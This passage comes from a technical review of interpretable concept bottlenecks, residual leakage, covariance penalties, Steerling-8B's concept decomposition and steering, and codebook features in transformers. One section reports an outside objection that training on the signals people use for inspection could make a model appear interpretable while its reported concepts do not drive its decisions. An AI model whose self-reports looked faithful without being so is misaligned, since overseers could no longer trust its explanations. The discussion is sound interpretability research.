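where p and q are its weights. As in the hybrid post-hoc model, an edit therefore changes the score by the same amount whatever the residual contains. A linear layer also can't decode a residual such as A xor B, so training gives the network little reason to build one for that layer.

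Even when the known and unknown embeddings are perpendicular, a copy of the concept in the unknown embedding can greatly weaken an edit. Suppose a hidden position could hold either lysine, which is positive, or leucine, which is neutral, and each embedding adds −1 to the log-odds of lysine for a negative protein and +1 for a positive one. For a negative protein the total is −2, so lysine has a probability of 12%. Setting the concept to "positive" changes only the known embedding's contribution, which brings the total to 0 and the probability to 50%. If the copy in the unknown embedding had changed too, the total would have been 2 and the probability 88%.

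The angle between the two embeddings matters more if a model adds them before the output layer, because the layer then applies the same weights to both. If the embeddings are (a, 0) and (b, 0), their sum is (a + b, 0), and no choice of weights can separate the concept from b. If they are (a, 0) and (0, b), the score of an amino acid with weights (1, 0) depends only on the concept. Orthogonality would then let the layer use the concept separately, but wouldn't force it to. The second embedding could also still repeat the concept, since (0, a) is orthogonal to (a, 0).

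The improvement in the image generators may have come from how networks learn. The known and unknown embeddings start from the same hidden state, so early in training they could easily encode the same feature in the same direction. The loss penalizes this, and the network can lower it by either rotating the copy or dropping it. If training sometimes drops the copy, steering improves. This would be consistent with the 5.7-point gain, but confirming it would require probing the unknown embedding in models trained with and without the loss.

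Duplication is especially likely in proteins because the amino acids determine the charge. If someone hides a tenth of a negatively charged protein and asks for a positive one, nine tenths of the evidence for "negative" remains in the input. The model needs much of that context in the unknown embedding to choose plausible amino acids. An unknown embedding that identifies the whole chain must also contain its charge, just as one that identifies a bird's species must also contain its wing colour.

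### Replacing the cosine

Later work by an overlapping group, *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), adapted the image design to predict how a cell's gene activity would change under a different treatment. It replaced the cosine with a penalty on covariance between the concepts and the unknown embedding, which Steerling-8B also uses. One reason is that a cosine requires vectors with the same number of entries. In simulated data with known answers, the covariance penalty gave better edits than the cosine in models with one score per concept. It also detects the copy in (a, 0) and (0, a), whose nonzero entries have a covariance of 1.

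*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that grade text. It attributes the high bias that remained under a cosine penalty to "information leakage" and recommends covariance as a practical compromise. The evidence is indirect because the score measures bias in the grades, not the information in the vectors.

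Covariance has the same limitation as the correlation-based methods for image classifiers. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this limitation on simulated gut cells from 150 donors. The model had to predict how a donor's cells would look in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. Tissue was a named concept but the donor was not, so the unknown embedding had to preserve the donor's individual traits when the tissue was edited. A score below 1 means that the edited cells match that donor's actual ileum cells better than a general population of ileum cells would.

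The covariance penalty worked well when the ileum shifted every donor's cells by the same amount, with scores between 0.06 and 0.09 on donors left out of training. In the second simulation, the ileum instead tripled a signature that was positive in some donors and negative in others. The signature averaged zero in both tissues, so the covariance was also zero, although the larger spread in the ileum could be used to identify the tissue. An unknown embedding could store the signature at its original strength, and the edit would fail to triple it. The scores rose to between 1.09 and 1.30, so the edits were worse than ignoring the donor.

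Adding a normalised version of HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence described earlier, lowered the score to 0.15. On real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the same addition lowered it from 0.96 to 0.41. Traeuble and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At ten times the best weight, the combined penalty raised the score above 2 in both simulations because the edited cells no longer resembled the target cells.

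## Known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, uses the covariance penalty that Andersson and colleagues used for single cells. It has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. According to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues explained the design in an August 2026 paper. The model has two unlabelled parts besides the named concepts, and for most of training the penalty against duplication covered only one of them.

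### Labels for passages, scores for tokens

Steerling is a *diffusion* language model. Like the protein models, it learns by filling in masked positions. To generate text, it starts from a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about until the block is full.

To label so much text with concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. They clustered and merged the tags into concepts ranging from broad topics to tone of voice. A second model then labelled about 11 billion passages. Each label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage, but not at which token.

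The concept loss has to allow for this. If k_t is the concept's score at masked position t, the model's probability that the concept occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

and the usual cross-entropy compares this with the label. One position with a score of 0.99 satisfies a positive label. So do 100 positions with scores of 0.05, which together give 0.994. The model can therefore detect a concept in a passage without giving it a high score at any single token.

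### How the hidden state splits

At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. A *known head* computes a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and each concept has its own vector Kᵢ, also of 4,096 numbers. An *unknown head* does the same for 101,196 concepts without labels, using scores uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ. The weighted vectors add up to

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ.

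Whatever these two sums leave out is ε = h − k̂ − û, so that

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Information can bypass the named concepts through either û or ε, so the residual path consists of both. Madsen and colleagues call ε alone the residual, but "remainder" is a less confusing name for it.

To save memory and computation, the model builds the vectors for all 101,196 unknown concepts from 256 basic directions. The unknown part, û, can therefore vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, however many unknown concepts are active, and ε has to contain whatever k̂ and û leave out.

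The output layer gives each possible token y a score by multiplying h by a list of weights W_y. This step is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

h·W_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The first term is a sum over the named concepts, and concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). A user can therefore read off the exact amount that "football" added to the score of the word "goal".

### An exact account that blocks nothing

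The split is exact because ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û, so it would be exact even if k̂ and û were random vectors. Adding the three terms cancels k̂ and û and leaves h. When the model uses its own predicted concepts, the output layer therefore receives h, as in an ordinary language model. Madsen and colleagues point out this identity in an appendix.

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6, with 2 points from known concepts, 3 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder. If two different heads assigned 5 points to known concepts and 1 to unknown ones, the remainder would fall to 0, but the total would still be 6 and the model would write the same text. The explanation of that text would be very different, and we couldn't tell from the output which explanation to prefer.

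The effect of an edit depends on whether the software recomputes the residual ε afterwards. If a user switches off "football" while û and ε stay fixed, the score drops by exactly the amount "football" had contributed. If the software recomputes ε, ε makes up the difference and the score stays the same. Even with ε fixed, û and ε may still contain evidence of football, just as the residual path of a bird classifier may contain the wing colour.

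Because all of h reaches the output, this arrangement helps explain why the concepts reduce accuracy so little. On seven benchmarks, Steerling scored about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size, which used two to 16 times as much computation. In small models, adding the concept module changed the relation between computation and loss only slightly. Since the output doesn't depend on the named concepts alone, these results don't show that those concepts are sufficient for generating text.

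The design therefore relies on training to make k̂ carry the concepts and to keep them out of the other two parts.

### The reconstruction loss

The unknown head learns to reproduce the part of h that the true concepts leave out. Let k̂* be the sum of the vectors of the concepts that the labels mark as present. The target for û is h − k̂*, and the *reconstruction loss* is the average squared distance between û and this target. This loss updates only the unknown head.

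Madsen and colleagues write that ε is zero when û matches its target. That holds when training has put the true concepts in place of the predicted ones. With predicted concepts, the remainder is

ε = h − k̂ − (h − k̂*) = k̂* − k̂,

which is the known head's error. If the head misses "football", ε supplies the missing football vector to the output layer. In the earlier notation, I(R;C|Ĉ) is then above zero. The remainder doesn't repeat what the head reported, but it lets the model use a concept that the user sees marked as absent.

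The reconstruction loss can also cause û to contain real copies of known concepts. Subtracting k̂* removes one vector per concept, but the backbone may also encode a concept such as football along a second direction. That second encoding remains in the target, so the loss trains û to reproduce it.

### The cross-covariance penalty

To counteract this, training penalises covariance between k̂ and û. Take the n masked positions in a batch. Let Φ be the table of their k̂ vectors, with the average vector subtracted from each row, and let Ψ be the same for û. The penalty is

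L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1)),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and d is 4,096. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ pairs one number in û with one number in k̂ and is large if they rise and fall together. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a linear version of the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion and cite Andersson and colleagues for its use in separating concepts. Gradients flow only through û, and the penalty treats k̂ as fixed.

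For cells, the penalty compares the unknown factors with the concept *scores*, while in Steerling it compares û with k̂, which combines 33,732 scores into 4,096 numbers, so correlations can cancel. Suppose two independent, equally common concepts have the same vector K. Then k̂ contains (k₁ + k₂)K. If û contains k₁ − k₂, its covariance with k₁ + k₂ is the variance of k₁ minus the variance of k₂, which is zero, even though û is strongly correlated with each concept. The vectors don't have to be identical, because with more concepts than dimensions some combination of their vectors always adds up to zero.

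Both versions also need a way to keep the network from simply shrinking the unknown part. Andersson and colleagues rely on a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but this can't prevent shrinking by itself because dividing positive numbers by 100 leaves them positive. Steerling's reconstruction loss is a better safeguard because it rises if û becomes much smaller than its target.

Madsen and colleagues argue that covariance is exactly the right thing to penalise because the output layer is linear. They correctly say that if k̂ and û have zero covariance, their contributions to any token's score are uncorrelated too. But they also conclude that the two parts then don't encode overlapping information. This doesn't follow, because one part can contain a nonlinear copy of something in the other even when their covariance is zero, as with the black-wing unit described earlier.

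Suppose k̂ contains a variable a that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and û contains a². The covariance of a and a² is the average of a³ minus the average of a times the average of a², or 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0. But a completely determines a², and a² provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in a. For example, a could be 1 in formal passages, −1 in casual ones and 0 in all others, so û would indicate whether a passage is either formal or casual. If a user removes "formal" from k̂, û still contains that information, and the penalty doesn't discourage this because the covariance is already zero.

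### What the penalty moves into the remainder

During pretraining, which used 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty did not cover ε. This matters because û and ε always add up to h − k̂, so their covariances with k̂ add up as well:

Cov(û, k̂) + Cov(ε, k̂) = Cov(h − k̂, k̂).

The unknown head can't change the right-hand side, because neither h nor k̂ depends on its output. Any covariance it removes from û therefore moves to ε. Both û and ε go straight to the output layer, so this shift alone does not reduce duplication across the residual path as a whole.

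In mid-training, a later phase that used another 150 billion tokens, Madsen and colleagues replaced the penalty with two terms of half the weight each, one for û and k̂ and one for ε and k̂. If only the unknown head could change, the penalty would be lowest when the total covariance with k̂ was split evenly between û and ε. Reducing the total requires changing the backbone.

It is unclear how much the penalty affects the backbone. As defined, the original loss updates only the unknown head. But Madsen and colleagues justify the second term by saying that, once û always comes from the unknown head, the original penalty puts no pressure on the backbone's remainder. This suggests that the penalty did put pressure on the remainder earlier, when training sometimes used h − k̂* in place of û.

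### Feeding in true concepts and dropping the remainder

Independent training on true concepts would stop the language-model loss from pushing extra information into the concept scores, but the model would never learn to work with its own predictions. Madsen and colleagues therefore replace the predicted k̂ with k̂*, which uses the true concepts, with probability α. They started with α at 1, lowered it to 0.5 over the first half of pretraining, and reduced it to 0 during mid-training. They also sometimes replace û with its target, h − k̂*, on a similar schedule.

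The effect of substituting true concepts depends on when the code computes ε. If it computes ε before the substitution, the output layer receives h + k̂* − k̂, which is the hidden state with the known head's mistakes corrected using the labels. If it computes ε afterwards, ε cancels the correction and the output layer receives h as usual. When training substitutes both parts, the two substitutes, k̂* and h − k̂*, also add up to h.

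Dropout on the remainder ε is the only measure that regularly withholds information from the output layer. It sets parts of ε to zero at random, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, so the output layer has to rely more on k̂ and û. This trains the backbone and the known head to put useful information into k̂, but not to remove the same information from ε. At test time, dropout is off and the output layer receives all of ε.

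Mid-training also limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones. This shortens explanations but doesn't reduce what reaches the output, because ε takes up everything the limit excludes.

### The measures and how they changed with scale

Madsen and colleagues follow four measures on text held out of training. *Concept loss* is the loss on the passage labels described above. *Dependence* is the value of L_indep between k̂ and û, so even after mid-training it leaves out ε. *Concept share* is

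(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over predictions. *Alignment* asks whether a concept's vector raises the scores of fitting words. A language model compares the concept's description with the words its vector favours most and gives a rating from 1 to 5.

The concept share counts unknown concepts as concepts, so a value of 0.876 could mean that named concepts supply nearly all the points or hardly any. Because it uses absolute values, the share can also understate the remainder's importance. If the three terms are +10, −9 and +1, the concept share is 95%, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2. A û that copied football from k̂ would also raise the share as much as one that added something new.

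Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models to see how the measures change with size, including both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. All four measures improved with more computation in both kinds. The researchers then predicted the values for Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest group of small models. They made one set of predictions from total computation alone and another from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens as separate variables.

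| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept share (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling's known and unknown parts were less dependent than the first prediction implied, which is the result Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but their dependence was about two and a half times as high as the second prediction. The second method fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation in dependence compared with 75% for the first, so there is no good reason to prefer the first comparison, which is more flattering. The results from the small models also don't show whether dependence approaches zero. In the fit based on computation,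 the 90% interval for its eventual level runs from 0 to about 3.7.

L_indep is also hard to compare across model sizes because it measures squared covariance divided by d², which depends on the network's width and the vectors' magnitudes. Suppose k̂ and û each contain the same yes-or-no signal along one direction, at a fixed strength. The signal is fully duplicated at any width, but the penalty falls by a factor of 144 as the width grows from 320 to 3,840, the range of the small models' backbones. If the signal grows stronger in wider networks, the fall is smaller or disappears. Dependence improved mainly with the number of parameters and hardly with the number of tokens, so part of the improvement may come from width alone. A measure in bits, or a probe for known concepts trained on û and ε, would avoid this problem.

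### Dependence during training

Steerling's dependence stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The table gives its value at the end of each training phase. The last phase, post-training, taught the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
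| Concept share | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Madsen and colleagues attribute the late rise in pretraining to two schedules. By then, training was masking most of the input and feeding in true concepts less often than at the start. They suggest that the two heads came to rely on overlapping information. Because these changes coincided, the evidence can't separate their effects. A change in scale may also have contributed, since the penalty doubles if both k̂ and û vary 20% more strongly, even when the correlation between them stays the same. Over pretraining, the concept share rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

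Mid-training lowered dependence by 19%, but this is not clear evidence for the new two-term penalty, because the phase also changed the masking, the data, the dropout rate, the learning rate, the number of active concepts and the use of true concepts. Post-training kept the same interpretability losses, yet dependence rose by 85%, from 1.550 to 2.863, its highest reported value. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone using the instruction-following version. The concept share and alignment improved during post-training even though dependence rose, so neither can substitute for measuring overlap.

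Madsen and colleagues ended each training run of the smaller models with an *annealing* phase, in which they lowered the learning rate to zero, stopped feeding in true known concepts and limited the number of active concepts. Dependence fell from between 30 and 80 to between 5 and 20, a three- to tenfold reduction. The concept share moved by at most 0.02, so the remainder did not simply replace the unknown part. Before annealing, computation explained only 14% of the variation in dependence, so the claim that separation improves with scale applies only to annealed models.

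### What the ablations tested

Madsen and colleagues tested seven design choices on models with backbones of about 1.5 billion parameters, but they never removed the covariance penalty or changed its weight. They also didn't track dependence, so the results can't show whether any of the seven choices affected it. The cell work compared the covariance penalty with the cosine penalty, which doesn't show how much either improves on having no penalty. The case for the penalty in Steerling rests on its definition and on a measurement of the penalty itself.

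The clearest result came from removing ε, which left the output layer with only k̂ + û and made the concept share 100% by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the four answers gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. Validation loss was also worse throughout. Evidently ε carries information that the model needs and that k̂ and û did not learn to replace.

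Some of that need comes from compressing the unknown vectors by building them out of 256 directions. The concept share was about 0.90 with a separate vector for every unknown concept, compared with 0.80 for the compressed version. Accuracy did not change, which makes sense because ε supplies whatever û cannot represent. Madsen and colleagues chose the compressed version, which makes this part of the model about 15 times smaller at Steerling's size.

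Using true concepts in training affected what the vectors meant. When α fell to 0 during pretraining instead of stopping at 0.5, alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7, though general language ability was the same. A model can therefore write equally well while its "football" vector has little to do with words about football. In Steerling itself, α reached 0 during mid-training without lowering alignment, so true concepts seem to be needed mostly while the vectors are first being learned. Lowering the corresponding setting for the unknown head had little effect.

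### Steering through the backbone

Steering in Steerling adds a concept's vector to the hidden states rather than changing the concept's score in the bottleneck, so it doesn't directly test whether the named concepts control the text. It scales the vector K_c to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ, and adds it at every masked position in every layer of the backbone from a chosen one onwards. The strength γ differs between concepts so that the largest effect on any token's score is always the same.

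The altered hidden states then pass through the rest of the backbone, so the edit can affect k̂, û and ε together. Since these three parts add up to h, the output layer still receives all of h. Deleting both heads after training would therefore leave the steered text exactly the same, as long as the vector K_c was kept. Successful steering shows that the backbone and output layer respond to the direction K_c, but it can't show that the concept's score controls the output. It also can't rule out a copy of the concept in û or ε, because the edit can change that copy and the one in k̂ at the same time.

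Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 randomly chosen concepts. They steered the model toward one concept at a time as it continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

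| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model brought out the concept slightly more than describing it in the prompt, but the text was much worse. Steering the mid-trained model instead improved the ratings for both the concept and the text, but their harmonic mean was still slightly below the prompted pretrained model's. The comparison does not include prompting the mid-trained model.

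Steering worked poorly for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Their bottleneck scores stayed near zero even while the method added their vectors to the hidden states. This can happen because the known head and the vectors K have separate weights, so adding K_c does not necessarily raise the head's score for concept c. Unless later layers removed the added vector, it must have ended up in other known concepts, in û or in ε. The direction of a named concept can therefore pass through the residual path while the bottleneck scores that concept near zero.

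Madsen and colleagues responded by including steering in the model's training. In four short phases near the start of mid-training, they added concept vectors to the hidden states and used two extra losses, one rewarding a high score for the added concept and the other rewarding words typical of it. In a separate test on 10 billion tokens, this raised the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. The model also learned to activate the added concept after a single injection.

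During this training, however, the added concept always matched the text, because the vectors went only into positions that the labels linked to that concept. The model was therefore never trained on a conflict, such as a "business" vector added where the hidden state represented football. A harder test would set the business score in the bottleneck to 1 halfway through a football match report and leave û and ε unchanged.

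Suppression subtracts the concept's vector from the hidden states and also, after the bottleneck, lowers the scores of words that the vector makes more likely. This second step leaves all other words alone, because a plain subtraction would raise the scores of words that the vector makes less likely, which for a concept about publishing included "problem" and "breakpoints". Suppression can keep publishing words out of the text even when û or ε raises their scores, so its success doesn't show whether those parts contain the concept. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates suppression, steering towards a topic and combining several concepts, but such demonstrations have the same limitation.

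### An outside objection

The forum user simulus raised a related concern in *simulus shortform* after the release in February, before the detailed paper. They described the concept loss as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts it reports have no causal effect on its decisions.

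The exact split of the scores answers part of this objection, because each named concept contributes a definite number of points, and changing its score while û and ε stay fixed changes the output scores by a known amount. But the same split would exist if the heads had learned nothing, so it can't establish that the model depends on the concepts it reports. Madsen and colleagues criticise ordinary probes for showing that information is present without showing that the model uses it, but their own concept loss and dependence measure have the same limitation. The steering tests don't remove it, because they change the hidden state instead of the bottleneck.

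## Discrete codes learned without labels

Steerling's named concepts had labels from the start. Other networks learn a table of *codes*, numbered vectors that nobody names in advance, and pass on only the codes they pick. A researcher has to work out what each code responds to, because there is no true label to compare it with. Several codes may also carry the same information, which is another form of duplication.

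### Vector quantisation

*Vector quantisation* replaces a hidden vector with an entry from a learned table. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) do this in three steps.

1. Keep a table of K codes d₁, …, d_K, each with as many numbers as the hidden vector e.
2. Compute the squared distance ‖e − d_k‖² from e to every code.
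3. Pass on the nearest code in place of e.

Suppose e is (0.9, 0.2) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the layer passes on (1, 0). This layer does not pass on the difference between e and its code, (−0.1, 0.2), but the hidden vector upstream still contains it.

Choosing the nearest code causes a problem for training. A small change in e usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the true gradient is zero and the layers below learn nothing. The common remedy is the *straight-through estimator*, which computes the output as

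e + sg(d − e),

where sg, for "stop-gradient", treats its contents as a constant when gradients flow backwards. The output equals the code d, but e receives the gradient as if no rounding had taken place.

The codes themselves also have to learn. Dedieu and colleagues add the loss

‖d − sg(e)‖² + 0.25 ‖sg(d) − e‖².

The first term moves the chosen code towards the hidden vector, and the second pulls the hidden vector more weakly towards the code.

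The straight-through estimator doesn't always work. *Lngram* (2026) describes a memory in which thresholds turn a hidden vector into bits, and the bits give the address of a table entry. Training it with this estimator failed to converge. The method that worked compares the entries that other choices of bits would have retrieved, and uses the differences to approximate the gradient. Another common failure is *codebook collapse*, in which nearly all inputs get the same few codes.

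### Which signals codebook features quantise

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, insert tables of codes at every layer of a pretrained transformer and fine-tune everything on the original language-model loss. Each table compares its input with every code by cosine similarity and outputs the sum of the k most similar codes. A second loss keeps the codes close to their inputs. It has a stop-gradient on the input because letting this loss change the hidden states damaged the network's abilities.

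Whether a residual path remains depends on where the tables are placed. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens and an *MLP block* processes the token's own vector. Both add their results to the running vector. Tamkin and colleagues quantise these results just before they are added, but do not quantise the running vector itself.

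If the heads and the MLP blocks both have tables, only the token's own embedding and the chosen codes enter the running vector. Attention weights and neuron activations are still continuous, but they can affect the output only by changing which codes are chosen. Information can still bypass any single table, because the running vector carries the embedding and all earlier codes past it. For example, the codes from layers 0 and 1 form a residual path around a table in layer 2.

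The larger language models have tables on either the attention heads or the MLP blocks, but not both. With tables only on the heads, the MLP blocks add continuous vectors. These vectors contain no new information, because an MLP block processes one token at a time and can only rework that token's embedding and the codes already added there. With tables only on the MLP blocks, the heads bring in unquantised vectors from earlier tokens, which creates a full residual path.

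A single table can convey only a small part of what a hidden state holds. Choosing one code out of 10,000 conveys at most 14 bits, and choosing eight conveys at most 91, while a hidden state of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384. But the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and at 91 bits each, its 384 tables could convey 34,944 bits per token, more than the hidden state can hold. The limit on each table's capacity therefore does little to prevent the tables from repeating one another.

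### Swapping codes in a finite-state machine

To test whether codes match real features, Tamkin and colleagues generated data from a *finite-state machine*, so that they knew the data's hidden structure. The machine has 100 states, each of which can move to ten others with equal probability. The network receives a state such as 42 as two separate digits, so it has to combine them to identify the state. It has four layers and a running vector of only 128 numbers. The version they examined has tables on its heads and its MLP blocks and picks one code per table.

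Some codes in the last three MLP layers respond to particular states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron for each state, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases as the code, averaged 70.5% precision. The Stanford AI Lab blog post on the work gives the codes' figure as "over 97% precision".

In this version, making the codes readable left the network much worse at generating valid state changes. Only 63.65% were valid, compared with 96.77% for the original network, although next-digit accuracy fell only slightly, from 46.36% to 45.27%. Raising the number of active codes per table to 128, with tables of 20,000 codes, brought the share of valid state changes back to 95.82%. The tests of precision and control below use the version that scored 63.65%.

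For the control test, the researchers replaced the active codes with those of another state and recomputed everything after them. Across 500 random state changes, swapping the codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Swapping the code in just one MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

The test of changing one copy at a time also applies to codes. Several layers carry the state, and the running vector takes each layer's code past the next table. A user could swap a code that identifies state 42 with 97% precision and still get much the same prediction, because the other layers' codes still indicate 42. Tamkin and colleagues also note that several places in the network may represent the same information.

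The copies aren't exact. In the later layers, more codes respond to several states, and states that share a code tend to have similar next digits. The last MLP layer uses 247 codes, compared with 1,027 two layers earlier. By that layer, the network seems to represent its prediction more than the state itself.

### Language models with up to 410 million parameters

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, from the Pythia series, on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly, where k is the number of codes active in each code table.

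| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410M, no codes | 50.52% |
| 410M, codes on heads, k = 64 | 48.44% |
| 410M, codes on heads, k = 8 | 46.68% |
| 410M, codes on MLP blocks, k = 100 | 42.47% |
| 410M, codes on MLP blocks in 16 groups, k = 64 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codes | 46.75% |

The version studied most, with eight codes per head, lost 3.8 points, which made it about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. It also ran at about half the speed of the original, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost only 1.4 points with the same setting.

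To find topic codes, they selected codes active on more than half the tokens of a text, then checked by hand what the texts had in common. They found 18 codes for football, spread across eight heads. The topic is therefore represented in several places, although the codes may respond to different aspects of it.

They steered the model in two ways. The milder method replaced a head's least similar active code with its football code, or replaced several if the head had several football codes. The stronger method replaced all eight active codes with copies of a single football code. The share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% with the milder method and to 95.0% with the stronger one. For songs, the share rose from 20.0% to 32.5% and 85.0%, respectively.

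The gap between the methods fits the idea that the remaining codes preserve the old topic. But using eight copies also adds the football vector eight times, so some of the gain may come from the larger total addition. Replacing the other seven codes with neutral ones would distinguish between these explanations.

### Four bottlenecks that repeat one another

Dedieu and colleagues built a network with a simpler layout and no residual path. A transformer reads an agent's history of observations and actions, and its output is quantised into discrete codes. A small network then predicts what the agent will see next, using only these codes and the agent's upcoming actions.

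In the basic task, the agent moves at random through a room of 15 by 20 squares. The squares have only four colours, so the agent has to infer its position from its history. The network predicts the next three observations because predicting only one lets it use the same code for different places with identical neighbours.

Some versions have one table of 1,000 codes, and others have four such tables that all quantise the same hidden vector. To test whether the four tables encoded different information, Dedieu and colleagues recorded the chosen codes along many walks and trained a logistic regression to predict each table's code from the other three. They then averaged the accuracy across tables on new walks. They estimated that accuracy would be 0.20% if the tables were independent. The measured accuracy was 84.99% in the flat rooms, 99.06% in simulated 3D rooms, and 94.02% in a test with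 rooms the network had never seen.

Fano's inequality uses the error rate to bound the remaining uncertainty about a table's code. Given these accuracies, in the flat rooms a table's code carries on average at most 2.1 bits that the other three lack, and in the 3D rooms at most 0.17 bits. The true overlap may be larger, because a logistic regression can miss complicated dependence.

This isn't surprising. Specifying one of the 300 squares in a flat room takes 8.2 bits, and one table can convey almost 10. All four tables get the same hidden vector, and no part of the loss discourages them from encoding the same position.

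The redundancy did little harm to planning. Dedieu and colleagues count how often one code follows another after each action, turn the common transitions into a map, and run a standard shortest-path program on it. The table shows how often this produced a valid route that was shorter than the one the agent had already walked.

| Environment | One table | Four tables |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rooms, 4 colours | 99.55% | 96.59% |
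| Flat rooms, 12 colours | 97.09% | 99.75% |
| Simulated 3D rooms | 1.35% | 99.95% |

Four tables did slightly worse than one in the easiest case but far better in the 3D rooms, where training with one table didn't converge. They also cut training in the easiest case from about 8,300 steps to 4,000. The advantage seems to come from training rather than capacity, since a single table also solved the 3D rooms when each observation had its own reserved set of codes.

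The planning method depends on the redundancy. It treats two sets of four codes as the same place if they differ in at most one code. That works when each code identifies the place on its own, because a single mismatch is then probably noise. If one table encoded the row and another the column, two squares in the same row could differ in just one code, and the method would merge them.

Redundancy would be a bigger problem for editing. If one of the four codes were changed to another location, the other three would still represent the old one. The planning tests read the codes without changing them, so they don't show which location the predictions would follow. Dedieu and colleagues list the overlap as one of their method's two main limitations and want future versions to learn codes that don't repeat one another.

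### Codes beside a continuous model

In both cases so far, the network has to use its codes. Other designs compute codes from a continuous model that can still produce its output from its hidden states alone.

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, attaches a table of eight codes to V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict masked parts of videos. The model is frozen and doesn't use the codes, which are a way of reading it, like a probe. Each video produces 1,568 hidden vectors, and Liu represents the video by the most common code among them.

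The study measures how much this code reveals about which of two actions a video shows. It reports 0.036 for two of the pairs, including archery and bowling, and 0.117 for marching and archery. Liu labels these figures as bits, but they match the study's code frequencies only when calculated with natural logarithms. In bits, they are about 0.05 and 0.17, out of a possible 1 bit for two equally common actions. Five of the eight codes were used, and the same one was the most common for every action.

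Even these small amounts are uncertain, because there were at most ten videos per action. For two of the three pairs, the whole difference is about one video with a different code. The reported p-value of 0.00012 matches a calculation that counts each of ten videos 16 times, once per sampled frame, but frames from the same video aren't independent.

Liu reads the shared code as a sign that the model represents different actions in much the same way, but it could equally result from summarising 1,568 vectors with one of eight codes. A probe on the continuous vectors would help tell these explanations apart. The study doesn't compare the codes with such a probe, so it gives little evidence of how much the hidden states contain beyond the codes.

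Tamkin and colleagues measured what codes miss when a network hasn't adapted to them. When they froze the 410M model and trained the tables only to reproduce its hidden states, next-token accuracy with the codes in place was 28.35%, compared with about 46% when they trained the whole model. The codes therefore lacked a large part of what the frozen model used.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, use codes to improve accuracy.

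1. Average the hidden states of four neighbouring tokens into one "concept" vector, and split that vector into segments, one for each attention head.
2. Learn a table of 64 codes for each segment by vector quantisation.
3. From the earlier concept vectors, predict the next one as a weighted sum of codes.
4. Add this prediction to the hidden state of each token, and let the remaining layers predict the next token.

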